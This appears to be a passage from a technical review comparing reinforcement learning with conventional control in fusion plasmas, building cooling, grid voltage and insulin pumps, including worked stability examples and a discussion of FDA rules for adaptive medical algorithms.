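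Raising the plasma current increases the stored energy but lowers the safety factor. Making the plasma taller increases both, and extra heating mostly affects the energy. A controller can therefore increase the energy at the same safety factor by raising the current and the height together. Separate controllers for the two quantities could counteract each other, because correcting one quantity disturbs the other.

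Choi and colleagues trained one policy for up to 4,000 simulated episodes, equivalent to about nine days of plasma. They then changed the simulator's physics without retraining the policy and report that control remained robust. In another test, they added a constant error to the energy measurement. The policy brought the false reading back towards its target, as a feedback controller should, but this moved the true energy away from the target. If a sensor reads 20 megajoules too low, a controller that meets its target exactly leaves the plasma with 20 megajoules too much. A limit on stored energy would therefore need a margin for sensor error as well as model error.

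### Cooling buildings and data centres

Cooling plants change slowly, so a controller has minutes to choose its next input. They are difficult to control because every building is different. Demand depends on the weather and on who is inside, and a large plant has several chillers that affect one another. The controller must keep temperatures acceptable and the equipment within its operating range.

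*Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic et al., 2018) showed that a controller may need only a few hours of data. Lazic and colleagues made small, cautious changes to the cooling of a server floor during that time and fitted a linear model to the results. MPC then used this model to regulate temperature and airflow more efficiently than the existing PID controllers. They called this model-based reinforcement learning, although it consists of identifying a model and planning with it.

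Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a reinforcement learning agent in two commercial facilities with Trane Technologies, a building-management company. The agent first learned from recorded data, because random experiments in an occupied building are expensive and unsafe. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it ruled out some actions, then chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. It occasionally used the uncertainty in its predictions to choose an action it could learn from.

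| | Lazic and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Server floor in a data centre | University chiller plant and mixed-use building |
| Data before taking control | A few hours of cautious experiments | Recorded operating data |
| Control method | Linear model and MPC | Predicted energy use for each action |
| Handling of limits | Cautious experiments, then planning | Rules out actions before choosing |
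| Reported benefit | More efficient than the PID controllers | About 9% less energy at the university and 13% in the mixed-use building |

The energy figures do not show which method is better, because the sites differed and the saving depends on how well the previous controller was tuned. Live tests on occupied buildings are still stronger evidence than simulated comparisons, such as the one for the Brussels house, because they include faulty sensors, changing demand and other problems that a simulator may omit.

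The survey argues that reinforcement learning suits buildings because, unlike MPC, it doesn't require developing and maintaining a validated physics model for each one. Lazic and colleagues' result weakens this argument, because their MPC controller needed only a linear model fitted to a few hours of data.

Google's data centres are the best-known example in this field, but sources disagree about whether their controller counts as reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes it as such. Every five minutes, the controller collects data from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions with neural networks and chooses the one that uses the least energy within the safety limits. This description fits both reinforcement learning and predictive control, and the survey declines to count the system unless a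 public primary source establishes that it is reinforcement learning.

The review lists other uses outside the laboratory. In 2020, learned agents took over heating, ventilation and cooling in a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in Northern Europe after training in a digital twin, a simulator of that building. Another system manages cooling at sites of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, where cooling accounts for about 40% of energy use. These examples suggest wider commercial interest, but they add little evidence about how much energy learning saves because they lack comparisons like those of Luo and colleagues.

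### Voltage on power grids

Grid voltage must stay near its nominal value while demand and solar output change. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (2024) gives a typical permitted range of 0.9 to 1.1 times nominal. The physics of power flow is well understood, but an operator may not know the exact properties of every local line or how much solar power each house will produce. Controllers can change the voltage by adjusting transformers or by making inverters and batteries supply or absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work.

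The conventional solution is droop control, which absorbs reactive power in proportion to how far the voltage is above nominal. Let v be the voltage deviation, e the deviation without any control, k the gain and s the change in voltage per unit of reactive power. If the controller responds to the last measurement, then

v(t+1) = e − skv(t).

The voltage settles if sk is less than 1. With s = 0.05, k = 12 and e = 0.08, it settles at 0.08/1.6 = 0.05, or 5% above nominal. At k = 24, each error is 1.2 times as large as the last and has the opposite sign, so the voltage swings more and more widely until the equipment reaches its limits. A designer can prevent these growing swings in a neural network controller by limiting the slope of its response to less than 1/s.

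However, stability and the voltage limit can conflict. Since sk is less than 1, this controller leaves more than half of the deviation. If the voltage would otherwise be 22% too high, it remains more than 11% too high, which is outside the permitted range. A controller that adjusts its previous output a little at each step can remove the remaining deviation if the inverters have enough capacity.

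Most learned controllers handle voltage limits less strictly. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* reports that all the voltage-control methods it reviews penalise voltage deviations in the reward, often alongside terms for energy losses or cost. As with the penalties described earlier, a policy may then violate a limit if doing so improves the total reward.

Recent simulations show modest benefits. In *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation*, Wang, Jacob and colleagues (2026) used parked electric cars to support a standard 34-node test network. The learned policy performed about as well as a droop controller in normal conditions. Under heavy overload, it prioritized keeping the cars charged and available, and its voltage recovery was still within 10% of the droop controller's. Since the policy was no better at controlling voltage, the case for using learning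 here is that it can balance several goals.

*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024) addresses a complaint from grid operators, who want to adjust as little equipment as possible. The researchers tested their agent on 10,000 scenarios in a simulated 200-node grid with 17 adjustable transformers. The agent adjusted all 17 in 2,605 scenarios when it had no reward for leaving equipment alone, and adding such a reward reduced the number of adjustments. Despite the paper's title, this test took place in a simulator, and it does not show how the agent would handle delayed measurements or equipment that fails to respond.

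### Why insulin is hard to control

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated system reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes. The right dose varies from person to person and from day to day with meals, exercise, illness and stress. High glucose causes damage over years, while very low glucose can cause unconsciousness within hours. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

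The controller cannot take insulin back, and each dose acts for several hours. This resembles the braking problem of the car. Suppose one unit eventually lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL. A reading of 150 looks safe, but if 2 units have yet to act, glucose is heading for 50. Stopping the pump won't prevent this, so the person has to eat. A safe limit must therefore include the active insulin I as well as the glucose level G:

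G − 50I ≥ 70.

At 150 mg/dL, the person can have at most 1.6 units still active. The number 50 is uncertain, so a real controller needs a margin.

### Pumps that people already use

Commercial automated insulin delivery systems mainly use PID control or MPC. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) says the Omnipod 5 algorithm increases, decreases or pauses insulin based on current and predicted glucose. Users can switch to a manual mode, in which the pump follows a fixed programme.

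The iLet system, which FDA (2023) cleared for people aged six and over, learns more from its user. It starts with only the person's weight. Three algorithms then adapt the background, correction and meal doses for as long as the person uses the system. Users describe each meal as usual size, larger or smaller, without counting carbohydrates. This is learning-based control, but the clearance does not describe it as reinforcement learning.

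Fixed rules constrain the adaptive algorithm. An automatic correction based on the sensor can be at most 3 units, and a meal dose at most 24. If the sensor stops working, the system can continue for a limited time using past insulin requirements and finger-prick readings. A cap on each dose limits the harm from a single bad reading, but it doesn't keep glucose within bounds by itself. The system acts every five minutes, so repeated 3-unit doses would total 36 units in an hour. The algorithm also has to account for insulin that is still active from earlier doses.

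Beta Bionics tested its iLet in a randomised trial with 440 adults and children at 16 US sites. Some used iLet for 13 weeks, and the others continued their usual treatment with a glucose sensor. According to Innolitics, a regulatory consulting firm, time in the target range rose by 12 percentage points with iLet, almost three hours a day. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over recent months, fell by 0.56 percentage points. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell slightly, so more time at low glucose does not explain the drop in HbA1c. These changes are all measured from baseline, so the benefit over usual treatment could be smaller if the other group also improved.

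### Reinforcement learning in diabetes

A neural network controlled insulin about as well as MPC in a small trial. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports a randomised crossover study in which the same people spent 86.1% of the time in range with the network and 87.5% with MPC. They spent about the same time below 70 mg/dL with each. The network needed one-sixth of the computation, which could matter in a small, battery-powered pump. Engineers can train such a network to copy the outputs of an existing controller, so it need not come from reinforcement learning.

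Reinforcement learning for automated insulin pumps has been tested mostly on virtual patients. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review, describes one policy that simulated patients used without announcing their meals. Newer work on safety also relies mostly on virtual patients. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned model with a planner and a safety layer that keeps every dose within a programmed range. Zhang, Han and colleagues point out that an average across patients can hide low glucose in the most vulnerable ones. They use reinforcement learning only as an experimental way to guide the planner's search.

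*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a reinforcement-learning policy that learned by interacting with a model of patients and then set insulin doses for 16 people with type 2 diabetes. Their average daily glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL, with no severe low-glucose episodes. The trial had no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital under ordinary care. The policy adjusted a treatment plan, which is easier than controlling a pump every five minutes.

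### Rules for algorithms that change

US device rules are designed for products that stay largely the same after review. A manufacturer must usually resubmit a device after a significant change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Lowering Omnipod 5's minimum glucose target from 110 to 100 mg/dL was part of a new submission. Insulet, its manufacturer, supported the change with a simulated clinical trial in which the system with the lower target was no worse, by preset criteria, than the existing system in real use. Simulation therefore already counts as evidence for some changes to insulin controllers.

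The iLet can adapt its doses to the user without a new submission for each adjustment because FDA reviewed the adaptive algorithm as part of the device. A change to the algorithm itself may still require a new submission.

Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers seek advance permission for planned changes. A predetermined change control plan lists the changes, the tests each one must pass, and the expected benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the current guidance, which is not binding. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that under the previous version, a change that failed its tests could not go ahead unless the manufacturer resolved the failure.

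That version also covered updates that software makes by itself, which FDA (2024) called "continuous learning". In a webinar on that version, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials said that automatic updates add complexity and that clear boundaries on their range may help reviewers. Testing each update separately would be impractical for an insulin controller that updates itself every few minutes. The manufacturer would probably have to show in advance that every setting within the boundaries is safe, much as a robust controller must work for every model in a stated range.

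Innolitics' *iLet ACE Pump* (2026) lists such a plan in the insulin pump's April 2026 clearance, though this covers the pump and not the software that decides the dose. Oversight after a device goes on sale is less settled. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has asked FDA to report whether it needs new powers to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in use.

### How the four fields compare

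| Field | Furthest use of reinforcement learning in these studies | How it trained | Protection during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Up to a few seconds on real tokamaks | Simulators based on physics and past discharges | Short test windows and the ordinary control system |
| Cooling | Live tests at two commercial facilities | Recorded operating data | Restrictions on the actions it could choose |
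| Power grids | Simulated networks | Simulators | Not needed in simulation |
| Insulin | Doses for 16 hospital patients | A model of patients | Hospital setting |

Reinforcement learning has made the most progress where failures are tolerable or another controller can take over. A building warms slowly enough for staff to respond, and a research tokamak can survive many failed discharges, but a future fusion power plant could tolerate far fewer disruptions. Subbotin and colleagues suggest restricting learned control to a defined operating range and treating anything outside it as a failure that triggers the machine's protection systems. They also expect MPC and reinforcement learning to be used together, each for the tasks it suits.

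The published record probably makes learned control look more reliable than it is, because teams choose when to test a policy, which runs to describe in detail and whether to publish. Xing and colleagues present seven "representative" discharges out of more than ten. Both live cooling tests come from the companies that built the system. The samples are also small. At 95% confidence, ten stable discharges are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and 16 patients without a severe episode are compatible with a rate of up to 17%.

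Medical trials offer some protection against selective reporting. Researchers registered the 16-patient study publicly and chose its main outcome in advance, which would have made it harder to omit a disappointing result or switch to a more favorable measure. The tokamak and cooling papers mention no comparable registration.
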